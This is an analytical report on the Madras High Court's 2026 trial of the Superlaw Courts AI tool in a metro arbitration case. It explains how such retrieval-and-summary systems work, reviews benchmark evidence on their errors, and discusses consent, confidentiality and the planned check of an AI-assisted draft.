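Everyone who reported on the order says that both sides consented. According to RawLaw, CMRL's lawyers raised concerns that AI summaries might "subtly frame issues", and the joint venture's lawyers stressed accuracy. SupremeToday reports that both legal teams argued in favour of the trial and that the joint venture complained about thousands of pages of documents. These accounts are plausible, but none of the quoted passages of the order contains them. The passages do indicate that the lawyers took part in the demonstration, that both parties were provisionally satisfied, and that they agreed to the plan for a draft.

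Consent of this kind has limits because the judge who wanted to try the tool would also decide the case, and few lawyers would be comfortable refusing him. There is no sign that he pressured anyone. Still, a later court that relies on consent should give the parties an easy way to refuse, perhaps by letting them answer in writing through a court official who doesn't tell the judge which side objected.

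The news reports name lawyers only for the joint venture and CMRL, so it is unclear whether the three banks with a reported stake in the cases also agreed to the use of the software. If the record included the banks' own papers, the joint venture and CMRL may have agreed to put them into the software without the banks' consent.

Both sides agreed to the use of the AI tool, so Justice Venkatesh did not have to decide whether he could impose it on an unwilling party, and the January order is not authority for doing so. SupremeToday claims that he drew on Article 226 of the Constitution and Section 151 of the Code of Civil Procedure. Article 226 lets High Courts issue writs, chiefly against public authorities, and would be an odd basis for managing the papers in a commercial case. Section 151 is more plausible because it preserves a civil court's inherent power to make the orders that justice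 requires. But none of the published quotations mentions either provision, and none supports RawLaw's statement that the court found no law against such tools.

A court could arguably impose such a tool, because judges control how they organise their own work and a party can't veto a judge's choice of clerk or search software. Kerala's High Court made AI transcription compulsory in its trial courts without requiring the parties' consent in each case. But a witness can correct a transcription error as soon as the answer is read back, while a party who distrusts a summary of a huge record may have to go through the record again. Compulsion would then add to that party's costs.

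An unwilling party's best objection is confidentiality. *AI for Justice* (2026), a report by DAKSH, an Indian research group that studies the courts, urges caution about sharing data with outside bodies that don't have a court's public responsibilities. Justice Pratibha Singh of the Delhi High Court argued in Bar and Bench's *Develop dedicated AI platforms for courts to protect confidentiality* that courts need their own AI platforms because they cannot upload confidential files to publicly available ones.

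Superlaw Courts may well be safer than a public chatbot. The working note compares its digital workspace to a sealed record room in a judge's chambers. But a real record room belongs to the court, and its staff answer to the judge. The published extracts don't specify who runs the servers, how long documents are stored, or whether the developer's employees can read them. A party ordered to use the tool could fairly demand this information first.

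Telling the parties that a court will use AI requires less than getting their consent, but Indian courts often don't do even that. DAKSH's *The silent gatekeeper* argues that lawyers and litigants need to know when a court uses AI on their documents or hearings, and that at present most don't know what the software is checking. Even if a court decided it didn't need consent, it would have no good reason to keep the tool secret. In Chennai, both sides saw the software at work, received a written description of it, and had a week to find its faults before the judge relied on it. A court could offer all of this even to a party that objected.

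## How Superlaw Courts turns a case file into searchable answers

Before anyone asks a question, Superlaw Courts converts the scanned pages into text, sorts the papers and cuts them into excerpts. When a lawyer or the judge types a question, the tool searches for relevant excerpts. A component called "AI Partner" then restates or summarises those excerpts.

The working note lists these steps but does not explain the engineering behind them. Most software that answers questions about a collection of documents follows roughly the same design, called retrieval-augmented generation, a name that Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2020. Superlaw Courts probably works in a similar way, but it may do any of the steps differently.

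In an invented example, a contractor and a railway company are in a dispute over a station, and the record runs to 12,000 pages. Under the contract, the contractor was due to receive the site on 1 March 2012. A lawyer asks, "When did the contractor first give notice that the site was handed over late?" The key document is a letter of 19 March 2012, which the parties have filed three times. In it the contractor complains, "The northern work area, due on 1 March, is still not in our possession."

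### From scanned pages to text

After someone uploads the papers, the tool creates a separate digital workspace for the case. In a typical product, every document has a label for its case, and each search covers only documents with that label. A stricter design gives each case its own database and encryption key, so that a programming mistake is less likely to bring another client's papers into an answer. The note compares the workspace to a sealed record room, which could describe either design.

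The tool then runs OCR on the scanned pages, Sourav reported. OCR software usually starts by straightening the page and sharpening the contrast between ink and paper. It separates the text from stamps, signatures and table borders, and finds each line. A neural network, a program trained on many examples, then predicts the most likely sequence of characters in each line. Older programs cut out each letter and compared its shape with a stored set, which works badly when letters touch or the ink has faded.

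Good OCR software also stores the position of every word on the page, so a lawyer who later clicks on a source can see the right line highlighted in the original scan.

If the software gets 99% of characters right, a page of 2,000 characters will still have about 20 mistakes. Most do no harm, but a mistake in a date can matter. If the mistakes fell at random, the chance of reading all ten characters of a date such as 19.03.2012 correctly would be 0.99 to the power of ten, or about 90%, so about one date in ten would be wrong.

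In the invented case, the first copy of the letter is clean. The second has a rubber stamp showing that the railway received it on 22 March. The third is a photocopy of a photocopy, and the software reads "19 March" as "10 March".

Some newer systems use a language model that transcribes the whole page at once. These often handle handwriting and complicated tables better, but their mistakes can be harder to spot. Older OCR might turn "possession" into "posse5sion", an obvious error, while a language model might replace an illegible word with a plausible one. The published descriptions of Superlaw Courts don't specify which kind of OCR it uses.

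### Sorting the papers and removing duplicates

According to Bar and Bench, the tool groups related materials and removes duplicates. Grouping normally begins with finding where each document starts, because a court file may arrive as one PDF of several hundred pages. The software then extracts details such as the date, sender, recipient and exhibit number, and uses them to group a letter with its enclosures and the reply.

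A program can easily find exact duplicates by computing a short fingerprint, called a hash, from the contents of each file, because identical files always have the same hash. But three scans of one letter are different images with different hashes, so the program has to compare their text instead.

A common way to compare two documents is to list every run of five consecutive words in each. The program then divides the number of distinct runs found in both documents by the number of distinct runs in the two combined. The result is the Jaccard similarity, which is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no runs in common.

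Suppose the letter of 19 March has 204 words and therefore 200 runs. In the bad photocopy, the OCR software misreads four words that are far apart. Each mistake changes the five runs that contain the word, so the clean copy and the bad one share 180 runs out of 220 and score 0.82. The record also contains a draft that the contractor never sent, which differs from the final letter by one word. The draft and the final letter share 195 runs out of 205 and score 0.95.

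A program that treated everything above 0.8 as a duplicate would merge the unsent draft with the real letter. With a threshold of 0.9, it would still merge the draft and would also treat the bad photocopy as a separate letter. No threshold gets both right, because a poor scan alters the text more than a one-word change that matters greatly to a lawyer.

It is safer to keep every copy and show only one in the search results, with links to the others. In the invented case, this preserves the receipt stamp, which appears on only one copy and could matter if the contract's notice period starts on the day the notice arrives. "Removes duplicates" could mean hiding the extra copies or deleting them from the workspace. The lawyers would need to know which before relying on the tool to find every version of a letter.

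Leaving all the copies in the search results also has a drawback. If the tool passes only ten excerpts to its language model, three copies of one letter fill three of the ten places and may displace a document the lawyer has never seen.

### Cutting the text into excerpts

Next, the tool breaks the record into what Bar and Bench calls "logically coherent excerpts instead of mechanical page splits". Engineers call this chunking, as does SupremeToday's account of the order.

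Page breaks are a bad place to cut the text because they can fall mid-sentence. Suppose page 412 of the invented record ends with "The northern work area, due on" and page 413 begins with "1 March, is still not in our possession". If the tool cut there, the complaint would end up in a different excerpt from the work area it concerns. Cutting at the end of a paragraph or a numbered clause keeps the sentence whole.

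The length of the excerpts also matters. At 300 words a page, the invented record has 3.6 million words, or 18,000 excerpts of 200 words each. Much longer excerpts would mix several subjects, so a search for any one of them would match less well. Very short excerpts lose their context. For example, "We reject the claims in your letter" is useless to a reader who doesn't know which letter it answers.

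Developers usually deal with this by overlapping neighbouring excerpts by a sentence or two and attaching the document's date, sender, exhibit number and page to each one. These details also let the tool trace an answer to its source. The note doesn't explain how Superlaw Courts decides where a logical excerpt ends. Headings and numbered paragraphs would make that decision fairly easy in the pleadings and the award, but site diaries and meeting minutes are often much messier.

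### Searching by word and by meaning

The tool also indexes the record. For keyword search, an index lists every word with the excerpts that contain it, like the index at the back of a book. The software can then look up "notice" without scanning all 18,000 excerpts again.

Keyword search normally gives more weight to rare words. One simple formula for the weight is ln(N/n), where N is the total number of excerpts, n is the number that contain the word, and ln is the natural logarithm. If "contractor" appears in 9,000 of the 18,000 excerpts, its weight is ln(2), or 0.69. If "notice" appears in 900, its weight is ln(20), or 3.0. A match on "notice" counts more than four times as much as a match on "contractor".

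This works well for names and reference numbers, but it depends on the lawyer using the same words as the document. The contractor's complaint of 19 March doesn't contain "notice", "late" or "handed over". A later letter, dated 2 May and headed "Notice of late handover of site", matches the question much better.

Search by meaning is supposed to solve this problem. A neural network turns each excerpt into a vector, a long list of numbers, after training that gives passages with similar meanings similar vectors. The software does the same with the question and then looks for the excerpts whose vectors are closest to it. It often measures closeness by cosine similarity:

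cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

The question's vector is q, and the excerpt's is d. To calculate q · d, the software multiplies each number in q by the number in the same position in d, then adds the results. The length of a vector, ‖q‖ or ‖d‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Dividing by the lengths makes the score depend only on the vectors' directions. A score of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, and a score near 0 usually means that the texts have little to do with each other.

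Real vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the question's vector is (3, 4) and the contractor's letter has the vector (4, 3), the letter's score is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. If an invoice for canteen meals has the vector (4, −3), its score is (12 − 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.

A passage can score high without answering the question. "The site was handed over late" and "The site was not handed over late" often have similar vectors because they are about the same subject, even though they contradict each other. Search by meaning can also miss an exact reference number that keyword search would find.

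Many products therefore run both searches and combine the results. One common method gives each excerpt 1/(60 + rank) points for its place in each list and adds the two scores. In the invented case, the results might look like this:

| Document | Keyword rank | Meaning rank | Combined score | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of 2 May, "Notice of late handover of site" | 1 | 2 | 0.0325 | 1 |
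| Letter of 19 March | 38 | 1 | 0.0266 | 4 |
| Minutes of 7 March, recording the contractor's complaint that the area was unavailable | 70 | 9 | 0.0222 | 14 |

This order is backwards for a question about what happened first. The latest document ranks first and the earliest ranks fourteenth, so a language model that received only the top ten would not see the earliest. Both searches look for passages about late handover without sorting them by date. A tool can fix this by retrieving many more excerpts for such questions and sorting them by date, as long as the OCR software read the dates correctly. Because of the bad photocopy, the letter of 19 March might appear on the list a second time, dated 10 March.

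It is not publicly known whether Superlaw Courts searches by keyword, by meaning or both. LatestLaws reports only that it highlights key excerpts. The lawyers could have tested this during their week with the tool by wording the same question in two ways. If "late handover" and "delay in giving possession" brought up completely different letters, the tool would probably be relying too heavily on keywords.

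### Writing an answer from the excerpts

The AI Partner is used only in this last step. According to the note Sourav quotes, its role is "limited to re-expressing or summarising the retrieved excerpts in clear language".

In the standard design, the language model receives the question, the retrieved excerpts with their labels, and written instructions. The instructions are typically to answer only from the excerpts, cite the excerpt's label after each statement, and reply that the documents don't contain the answer if the excerpts don't answer the question. The software then turns each label into a link to the cited page.

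Such instructions help, but the model may still draw on what it learned in training. If it was trained on thousands of construction contracts, it may fill a gap with a typical 28-day notice period that the contract in the case file never mentions. Developers can catch some of these mistakes with ordinary code that checks whether the cited excerpt exists and contains any quoted words. Paraphrases are harder to check. Some products use a second language model to check whether the excerpt supports the sentence, but that model can be wrong too. The note gives the rule that the AI Partner must follow but doesn't explain how the software enforces it.

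In the invented case, a good answer based on the top ten excerpts would be that the earliest letter found is dated 19 March 2012 and appears at page 412, and that the copy at page 5,230 is stamped as received on 22 March. If the tool had searched more widely, the answer would also include the minutes of 7 March. The tool should not decide whether a complaint at a meeting counts as notice, because that depends on the contract and is for the lawyers to argue.

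A bad answer would be 2 May, with a working link to the letter headed "Notice of late handover of site". The letter is genuine and the date is correct, so a lawyer who clicked the link would find nothing wrong.

According to Sourav, the tool bases its answers on "identifiable portions of the record", so that the lawyers and the court can check the context themselves. But the links lead only to material the tool found, so they would not reveal the letter of 19 March.

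The same problem affects the tool's "not found" replies. TNPSC Thervupettagam's *Use of AI in the Madras High Court* (2026), a summary for people preparing for Tamil Nadu's civil service exams, says the tool should report that information is missing if the record doesn't contain it, and also "if the retrieved material does not support an answer". In the standard design, the model can apply only the second rule, because it receives a handful of excerpts out of 18,000. A "not found" reply therefore covers only the excerpts that the search returned. A second search with different words, such as "possession" or "access to site", might find the letter.

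### Who makes the tool, and what is still undisclosed

Superlaw, a start-up in Chennai, almost certainly made Superlaw Courts. Bar and Bench, Sourav and SupremeToday don't name a developer, but in its job advertisement *Legal Research Intern*, Superlaw invited law students to test its "Case Intelligence platform validated by the Madras High Court in January 2026". Although the advertisement doesn't name Superlaw Courts, the company's name, the city and the month all match, and Justice Venkatesh called the metro dispute the first case in which the court would use AI.

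"Validated" is the company's word, and it is too strong for the judge's provisional view of a demonstration.

Little else about the company is public. The advertisement mentions a founding team but gives no names, and the job site Foundit lists the employer as "SuperLawyer". eCourtsIndia's *The Complete List of Legaltech Startups and Companies in India (2026 Directory)* (2026) lists a "SuperLaw" but gives no founder, city or funding. This may be a different company, because the entry describes a platform for court services and finding lawyers, which doesn't sound much like software for reading case files.

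Superlaw also sells, or plans to sell, software that does more than search case files. In a notice for another job at the company, LawSikho, a legal education firm, describes a "flagship platform" that helps with legal research, drafting and finding material in case files. Legal research needs statutes and judgments from outside the record, which Superlaw Courts is not supposed to use. The court's version may be a separate product, or it may be the same platform with the outside sources switched off, in which case the court would need to know who can switch them on.

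The language model behind the AI Partner is also undisclosed. Superlaw could run a freely available model on its own computers or pay to use one that belongs to a larger company. In the second case, each question and the excerpts retrieved for it would normally leave the workspace, even if the rest of the record stayed there. The workspace would then be less closed than the comparison with a sealed record room suggests. The exact version of the model matters too, because a new one may answer the same question differently, which would make it hard to reproduce an answer from the interaction log a year later.

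How Superlaw Courts stores data is also undisclosed. *Report AI Committee*, Jawaharlal Nehru University's comments on the Supreme Court's draft regulations, notes that the judiciary has no comprehensive public framework for keeping, sharing and reusing its data. It also distinguishes using litigants' data to train or refine an AI system from using it to decide their case.

That distinction is relevant to Superlaw because its interns were to work with "real case files", and the duties in the job notice on LawSikho include helping engineers to "build and validate datasets". Neither advertisement identifies whose files these are, and there is no evidence that they include papers from the metro dispute. They could be public judgments or files that clients have agreed to share. But a party whose documents go into the tool would have good reason to ask the company for a written promise not to use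 them to improve its product.

The accounts of the January order also give no price for the tool and don't mention whether the court, the parties or Superlaw paid for the test. Superlaw may well have provided the tool for free, since it could then mention a High Court in its advertising, as it soon did. That would be normal for a short experiment. If the court wanted to use the tool in hundreds of cases, though, it would need to know the price and compare the tool with competing products.

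Superlaw has not published an accuracy test either. SupremeToday claims that such a tool could cut hearing times by 30–50%, "based on similar tools' efficacy", but it doesn't name the tools. Adalat AI's co-founder gave the same range for savings on clerical work. Even if the hearing-time estimate is right, it doesn't show that the tool is accurate, since a fast tool can still miss an important letter.

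The company does seem to test its software. It wanted interns to spend 20 to 25 hours a week trying the platform on case files and checking its output. One of their tasks was to help find out "where AI works in litigation—and where it doesn't". Superlaw was therefore still working on that question after the Madras demonstration, which is reasonable for a young product but hard to reconcile with the word "validated".

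A useful test would measure the search and the writing separately. Lawyers who knew a record well could prepare a hundred questions, including some that can't be answered from the documents, and count how often the tool retrieved the right excerpt and how often its answer matched that excerpt. If the tool answered "2 May" in the invented case, the test would show whether the search had missed the letter of 19 March or the language model had received the letter but failed to use it. The developers would need to know which had happened, because improving the language model wouldn't help if the search had missed the letter.

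## How often tools that answer only from supplied documents go wrong

According to the working note, Superlaw Courts will not hallucinate or fill gaps, but nobody seems to have published an accuracy test of the tool. The best available evidence comes from tests of similar systems that answer questions from documents the user supplies. All of those systems made mistakes, and some were wrong in nearly half of their answers.

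Even a tool that always reported when it found nothing could misread a date, miss a letter or distort what it found. A lawyer who opened the cited page would notice only some of these mistakes.

| What goes wrong | Example | Would the cited page reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The software misreads a scan | An invoice for Rs 3,800 becomes one for Rs 3,300 | Yes, if the link opens the original scan |
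| The search misses a relevant passage | The tool lists four delay notices when there were five | No |
| The summary changes the meaning | "We will consider an extension" becomes "CMRL agreed to an extension" | Yes, if the reader compares the wording |
| An accurate excerpt lacks needed context | The tool quotes a payment clause that a later amendment replaced | Only if that page mentions the amendment |

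### Misread scans

A tool that works well on clean digital files may fail on a court record full of photocopies. *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (2026) reports that one question-answering system scored 0.825 out of 1 on digital files, using a measure that combines the answer with its source. When the researchers turned the files into poor scans and read them with Tesseract, a free OCR program, the score fell to zero. It recovered to 0.756 with a newer model that reads each page as an image.

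But the newer reader's answer score was only 17.6% on genuine scans, which were dirtier and came from longer documents. A court testing such a tool should therefore use the worst pages in its own files.

OCR can also get nearly every character right and still lose the meaning. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) describes a contract in which someone had crossed out "ninety (90)" days and substituted sixty. The software dropped the line through the old figure, so the clause appeared to contain both deadlines, and the language model attributed the confusion to bad drafting.

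The test covered 570 difficult documents from 12 industries. On pages where formatting carried meaning, average OCR accuracy was 82.9%, but only about 53% of the answers were correct. Parties often amend construction contracts by hand, so crossed-out figures could realistically be a problem in a case like the metro dispute.

Indian scripts are even harder for software to read. Singh (2026), in *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?*, tested ten systems on Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. On clean computer-generated text, they scored between 91 and 98 out of 100 on a measure of matching characters and words. On 300 real scans, the scores ranged from 10 to 86, and nine of the ten systems did much worse. The scans showed single words and short phrases from old Sanskrit printing, which put systems designed for whole pages at a disadvantage.

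Tamil, the main language of Chennai, has its own script. In *IndicVisionBench* (2025), Meta's LLaMA-4 made about 39 word errors per 100 words of Tamil, compared with 27 for Hindi. Newer models may do better. The metro contracts and letters are probably mostly in English, but the Madras High Court could not assume the same of the documents in every case.

A more general test, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of how well current models handle images. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

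The 73% figure is a share of wrong answers, and the five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. More than half of the questions came with an image, and the researchers chose questions that some model had failed. Misjudged positions and miscounted objects made up 54 of the 73 percentage points, leaving 19 for misread text and all other visual errors. Position matters less in a letter than in a table, where the software has to match each number with the right row and column. The figure therefore does not show that 73% of a document tool's errors come from scans.

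The test suggests that a better language model won't necessarily fix a bad scan. Reading text in images was among the models' weakest skills, although people found it easy. When Kelly and colleagues let Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reason for longer, its reliability score rose by 42.4 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3.1 points on vision. In a tool like Superlaw Courts, the language model may receive only the OCR text, in which case it can't check whether a 3 in the text was an 8 on the page.

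### Passages the search misses

The software also has to find the right page. In *VELD-QA*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a failed search harms the answers. Human annotators wrote 15,000 questions about 5,859 PDFs and marked the pages needed to answer them. In one experiment, software retrieved three pages for each question and passed them to a language model.

For 153 of 1,039 questions, or about one in seven, the search missed at least one necessary page. On those questions, GPT-6 Astra and two Claude models scored 35–39 points lower than when the researchers gave them the right pages. When the search found every necessary page, their scores were only 1.9–4.2 points lower.

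Search results were worse for longer documents. One search method found 88.2% of the necessary pages in documents of up to 20 pages but 78.9% in those of 101 to 300 pages. All the documents were English PDFs created on a computer, so a scanned court record would probably be harder to search.

The same method found 82.9% of the necessary pages when it returned three pages per question and 94.8% when it returned ten. Missing about 5% is often tolerable if a lawyer wants one particular letter, but much less so if the lawyer wants every letter in which the contractor complained about late payment.

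Suppose the record contains 40 relevant passages and the search has a 5% chance of missing each one, independently of the others. On average, it will miss 40 × 0.05 = 2 passages. The chance that it will miss none is:

0.95^40 ≈ 0.13

So the lawyer has about a 13% chance of getting a complete list. The miss rate would have to fall to about 0.13%, or one passage in 780, for the lawyer to have a 95% chance of getting all 40.

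Real misses are not independent. If ten letters use the same unusual phrase, or come from the same badly scanned volume, the search may miss all ten. At the same average miss rate, clustering usually raises the chance of a complete list above 13%, but it also raises the chance of a search that misses many letters. A lawyer who checks a few results and finds them correct learns little about how many letters the search missed, because the missing letters aren't among the results.

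### When "not found" is false

Suppose the tribunal awarded the contractor money for idle machinery, and CMRL argues that no evidence supported the award. Someone asks the tool whether the record shows that machines stood idle. A site diary contains the entry "TBM stopped, no power" (TBM means tunnel boring machine), but the search misses it and returns ten excerpts about hire charges and maintenance instead. None of them answers the question, so the language model replies, as instructed, that the information was not found.

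The tool's reply is false and supports CMRL's argument, even though the tool used only the documents in the case and added nothing to them.

*When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) applies a distinction from database research to language models. Under a closed-world assumption, anything missing from the collection is treated as false, while under an open-world assumption it is treated as unknown. A "not found" reply justifies a firm "no" only if the search covered everything that could contain the answer. For example, if the parties agree that a register lists every delay notice, and someone has read the whole register, a missing entry is good evidence that nobody sent the notice. The notice's absence from ten excerpts of a huge record cannot support the same conclusion.

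A more honest reply would list the search terms, the number of excerpts the tool examined and any pages the OCR software could not read, so that the lawyer would know where to keep looking.

Language models also sometimes reply "not found" when the supplied documents contain the answer. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026), models refused to answer up to 29.7% of questions for which the retrieved passages contained enough information. They made the opposite mistake far more often, answering 40.0% to 99.3% of questions for which the evidence was insufficient. Some of those answers may have been correct from the models' general knowledge, but a tool restricted to supplied documents is not supposed to use that knowledge.

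Careful instructions reduce this kind of gap-filling, but they work less well when the search returns misleading text. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small language models that were explicitly told not to answer without evidence. They answered at most 3% of the questions when the answer was missing, but 13.6–74.3% when the search returned a fluent passage that supported a wrong answer. Larger models may resist such passages better, but a case file contains many of them, such as unsent drafts, superseded programmes and letters about a different station.

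The error rate also depends on how the tool searches. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) describes a test in which researchers removed the supporting passages from three collections and asked 400 questions about each. A system that could search repeatedly by keyword and by meaning gave wrong, unsupported answers 12.8% of the time. One that used explicit combinations of search words did so 8.3% of the time, possibly because a word search that finds nothing is a clearer sign that something is missing than a list of loosely related passages.

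### Summaries that change the meaning

At an arbitration event in Gujarat in 2026, Supreme Court Justice K.V. Viswanathan recalled the machine translation of his first judgment at the Court, according to Bar and Bench's *'Leave granted' became 'Chutti swikriti'*. The judgment opened with the words "leave granted", which mean that the judges have admitted a special leave petition. The petition then becomes a full appeal that they must decide with reasons. In the Hindi version, the phrase meant that the litigant's time off had been approved.

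The software chose a valid meaning of "leave", but the wrong one for the context. The same mistake can occur with other legal terms in an English summary. In many construction contracts, for example, an employer who "determines" the contract ends it, while an engineer who "determines" a claim decides how much it is worth. A summary that used "decided" in both places would read smoothly but misstate what the employer did.

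In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight combinations of search method and language model on 317 questions about the European Union's data protection law and a national civil code, and checked the answers claim by claim. The system with the best overall results, which combined keyword search with GPT-5, made at least one unsupported claim in 20.1% of its answers about the data protection law and 8.3% of its answers about the civil code. The worst systems, which used a small Llama model, did so in nearly half of their answers.

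Most of the faulty answers contained only one unsupported claim. On data protection, the GPT-5 system averaged about 18 claims per answer, and only 1.5% of them lacked support, but this was enough to affect one answer in five. A draft of the facts in the metro dispute would contain far more than 18 claims, so at a similar error rate it would almost certainly include some mistakes.

The exact percentages should be treated with some caution. Das and colleagues also give a stricter count of only the claims that the evidence contradicts. By their definitions, this should never exceed the broader count, but for several systems it does. The models tested were also older than the best now available. On the other hand, the test was easier in one respect, because statutes are tidier than a box of site correspondence.

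Questions containing false assumptions caused particular trouble. When a legal expert wrote such questions, the GPT-5 systems made unsupported claims in about 23–39% of their answers. Lawyers often write questions like this, sometimes on purpose. For example, "When did CMRL agree to extend the deadline?" assumes that CMRL agreed, and a tool may answer with the date of a letter that only promised to consider the request.

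An older, better-known study on a related question, *Hallucination-Free?* by Magesh and colleagues, tested commercial legal research products from 2024. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026) gives their hallucination rates as 17–33%. Those products searched large libraries of statutes and judgments and had to work out which law applied. The rates are now mostly of historical interest, and they don't measure how well a tool reads one case file.

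A newer test of legal research produced better results. Vals AI's *VLAIR* asked three legal products, ChatGPT and a control group of lawyers 200 questions about American law. The four AI products scored within four points of each other and above the lawyers, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). This test also involved research in outside sources, which the Madras tool is not supposed to do. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes figures for how often models guess when they lack a fact, but it asks questions without supplying documents, so those figures don't measure this kind of tool either.

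An answer can link to the right page and still be wrong. In the VELD-QA experiments, two older Gemini models often gave wrong answers even when the search had found every necessary page. In 87% of these errors, according to Sourati and colleagues, the model cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it. Tables in financial reports were especially difficult, and nine models averaged only 28.9% on them even with the right pages. Construction claims depend heavily on similar tables of quantities, rates and payments, so a lawyer should check any figure the tool takes from such a table against the original.

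### Accurate excerpts that leave something out

Accurate excerpts can still mislead if relevant passages are missing. For Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report*, published in February 2025, testers asked four legal AI products to extract every passage in a contract that disclaimed a warranty. Each product found at least one of the three passages, but none found all three, so a lawyer who read only the extracted text would misunderstand the contract.

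Omissions from a summary are hard to catch, and having a second AI system check for them helps only a little. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports a test of AI checkers on AI-written medical notes from which researchers had deliberately removed information. The best checkers caught only 24.6–36.9% of the omissions. In an earlier study cited in the paper, doctors who could not see the source caught about a quarter to a third.

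These rates may not apply to a legal summary, because they come from medical notes and the researchers planted the omissions themselves. Checking a legal summary should be similarly difficult, though, because the checker again has to know the source and decide what was important enough to include.

*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) treats hallucinations as inherent in the technology and proposes software that flags possible omissions and unsupported claims for a human reviewer. A similar tool for arbitration records could start from a list of facts that each side considers essential and show which are missing from the summary.

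### How people compare

A tool with a 10% error rate could still be an improvement if people make more mistakes. In the February 2025 test, Vals AI gave the same tasks to lawyers who didn't know they were taking part in a study. The lawyers scored 70.1% on questions about documents, while the four AI products scored between 72.7% and 94.8%. On summaries, the lawyers scored 50.3% and the products scored between 58.9% and 77.2%.

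The companies could withdraw their products from any task before publication, which probably inflated the published scores. An AI system marked the answers against lists of required points, which may have favoured long, thorough ones. *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) also found that human summaries scored below AI ones, and that some evaluators mistook the human summaries for AI output. But their writer may have kept them short because they were for an academic exercise. A judge might prefer a short summary by someone who knew which documents mattered.

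Searching a large collection is closer to what Superlaw Courts does. The law firm Redgrave compared methods of finding relevant documents among 45,004 from opioid litigation. An expert read a random sample of 1,000 and judged 73 relevant. A generative AI tool found 64 of the 73 (87.7%), but the expert considered only 28.6% of the documents it selected relevant. Junior lawyers working with an older machine-learning tool found 47 (64.4%), and 39.2% of their selections were relevant.

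Cormack and Grossman (2026) argue in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* that this comparison was unfair because the junior lawyers could reject documents that the older tool had selected, while nobody filtered the AI tool's choices. With the same human filter on both, the older tool found 64% of the relevant documents and the AI tool 59.5%. They developed a rival search method, so they are not neutral, but their objection is a good one.

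Their analysis also shows how much people disagree about relevance. The junior lawyers rejected 34% of the documents the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those the lawyers had accepted. One archivist who judged the same documents twice was not fully consistent. In the metro dispute, the two sides also have opposite interests, so a single accuracy score for "finding the relevant documents" would depend heavily on who decided which documents were relevant.

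Human and AI searches can also be about equally incomplete. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), two human teams and two runs of GPT-5.4 screened studies by title and abstract. Each found 82.3–82.9% of the 316 studies later confirmed as suitable, missing about 55. A lawyer who replaced a manual search with an AI search of that quality would save time without finding more. Doing both could find more, as long as the two searches didn't miss the same documents.

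## The draft order, the parties' check and the hearings of February 2026

Justice Venkatesh's main protection against the tool's mistakes was to have the opposing lawyers read what it produced. Under the plan he recorded in January, Superlaw Courts would help prepare a draft of the facts and arguments, both sides would check it, and he would then decide the metro cases himself. No public source shows whether this happened.

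### From the draft to the decision

Indian judgments usually begin with the history of the dispute and each side's arguments, followed by the judge's reasons. The AI-assisted draft was to cover only the first part. The plan had four steps:

1. The tool helps prepare a draft setting out the facts, pleadings, evidence, tribunal findings and arguments.
2. Both sides receive the draft, and reliance on AI ends.
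3. The lawyers check that it records the facts and their submissions accurately.
4. The judge decides the cases and writes his reasons.

The accounts differ on when reliance on AI would end. Sourav quotes the order's wording as "upon such circulation", which is before the lawyers start checking. Bar and Bench put it after the check. LatestLaws reported that the parties would also have access to the tool for "verifying draft orders before finalisation", in which case AI would still be in use during the third step.

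A lawyer who checks the draft with the same software may repeat its mistakes. If the tool missed a letter when it prepared the draft, a similar search could easily miss it again. The lawyers would do better to compare the draft with their own files and chronologies.

Corrections raise a similar problem. If the joint venture complained that a paragraph left out one of its letters, and someone asked the tool to rewrite the paragraph, the new version could contain a new mistake, so both sides would have to check it again. It would be simpler for a person to add the missing sentence.

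The published extracts from the order also don't cover what would happen if the two sides wanted different corrections. If the draft stated that CMRL handed over a station site on 1 March and the joint venture said it was 1 June, the judge could record that they disagreed. He could also record the date the tribunal had found, since he can't reweigh the evidence in a Section 34 petition. If he picked a date himself, he would be settling a disputed fact when he was supposed to be correcting a summary.

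Even so, the check in Chennai was meant to let the lawyers correct the facts while the result was still open, a chance that litigants in India rarely get. They normally first see a judge's account of the facts when he delivers his judgment, and if it is wrong, they have to ask for a correction or a review, or appeal. English judges often send the lawyers a confidential draft of the whole judgment, but by then the judge has decided the case, and the lawyers mostly point out typing errors and other obvious mistakes. A judge could use the same check on a draft written by a clerk, so this benefit doesn't depend on AI.

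### The February timetable

The January order set a tight schedule.

| Date in 2026 | What was due |
|---|---|
| 28 January | Demonstration of the tool and common order |
| About 4 February | End of the lawyers' week with the tool |
| 12 February | Start of the final hearing |
| 13 February | End of the petitioners' submissions in Nos. 250 and 251 of 2022 |
| 17 and 18 February, 2.15 p.m. | Reply arguments |

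Only SupremeToday gives the dates after 12 February, although Bar and Bench also mentioned a detailed schedule for submissions and replies. Nos. 250 and 251 are two of the four petitions that almost certainly challenge an award. The news reports give no separate dates for the other two, Nos. 247 and 248, so the judge may have heard those arguments already or planned to hear them together.

None of the reports gives a date for the draft. It could hardly have been complete before 18 February, because it had to include both sides' arguments and the lawyers were still due to argue that afternoon.

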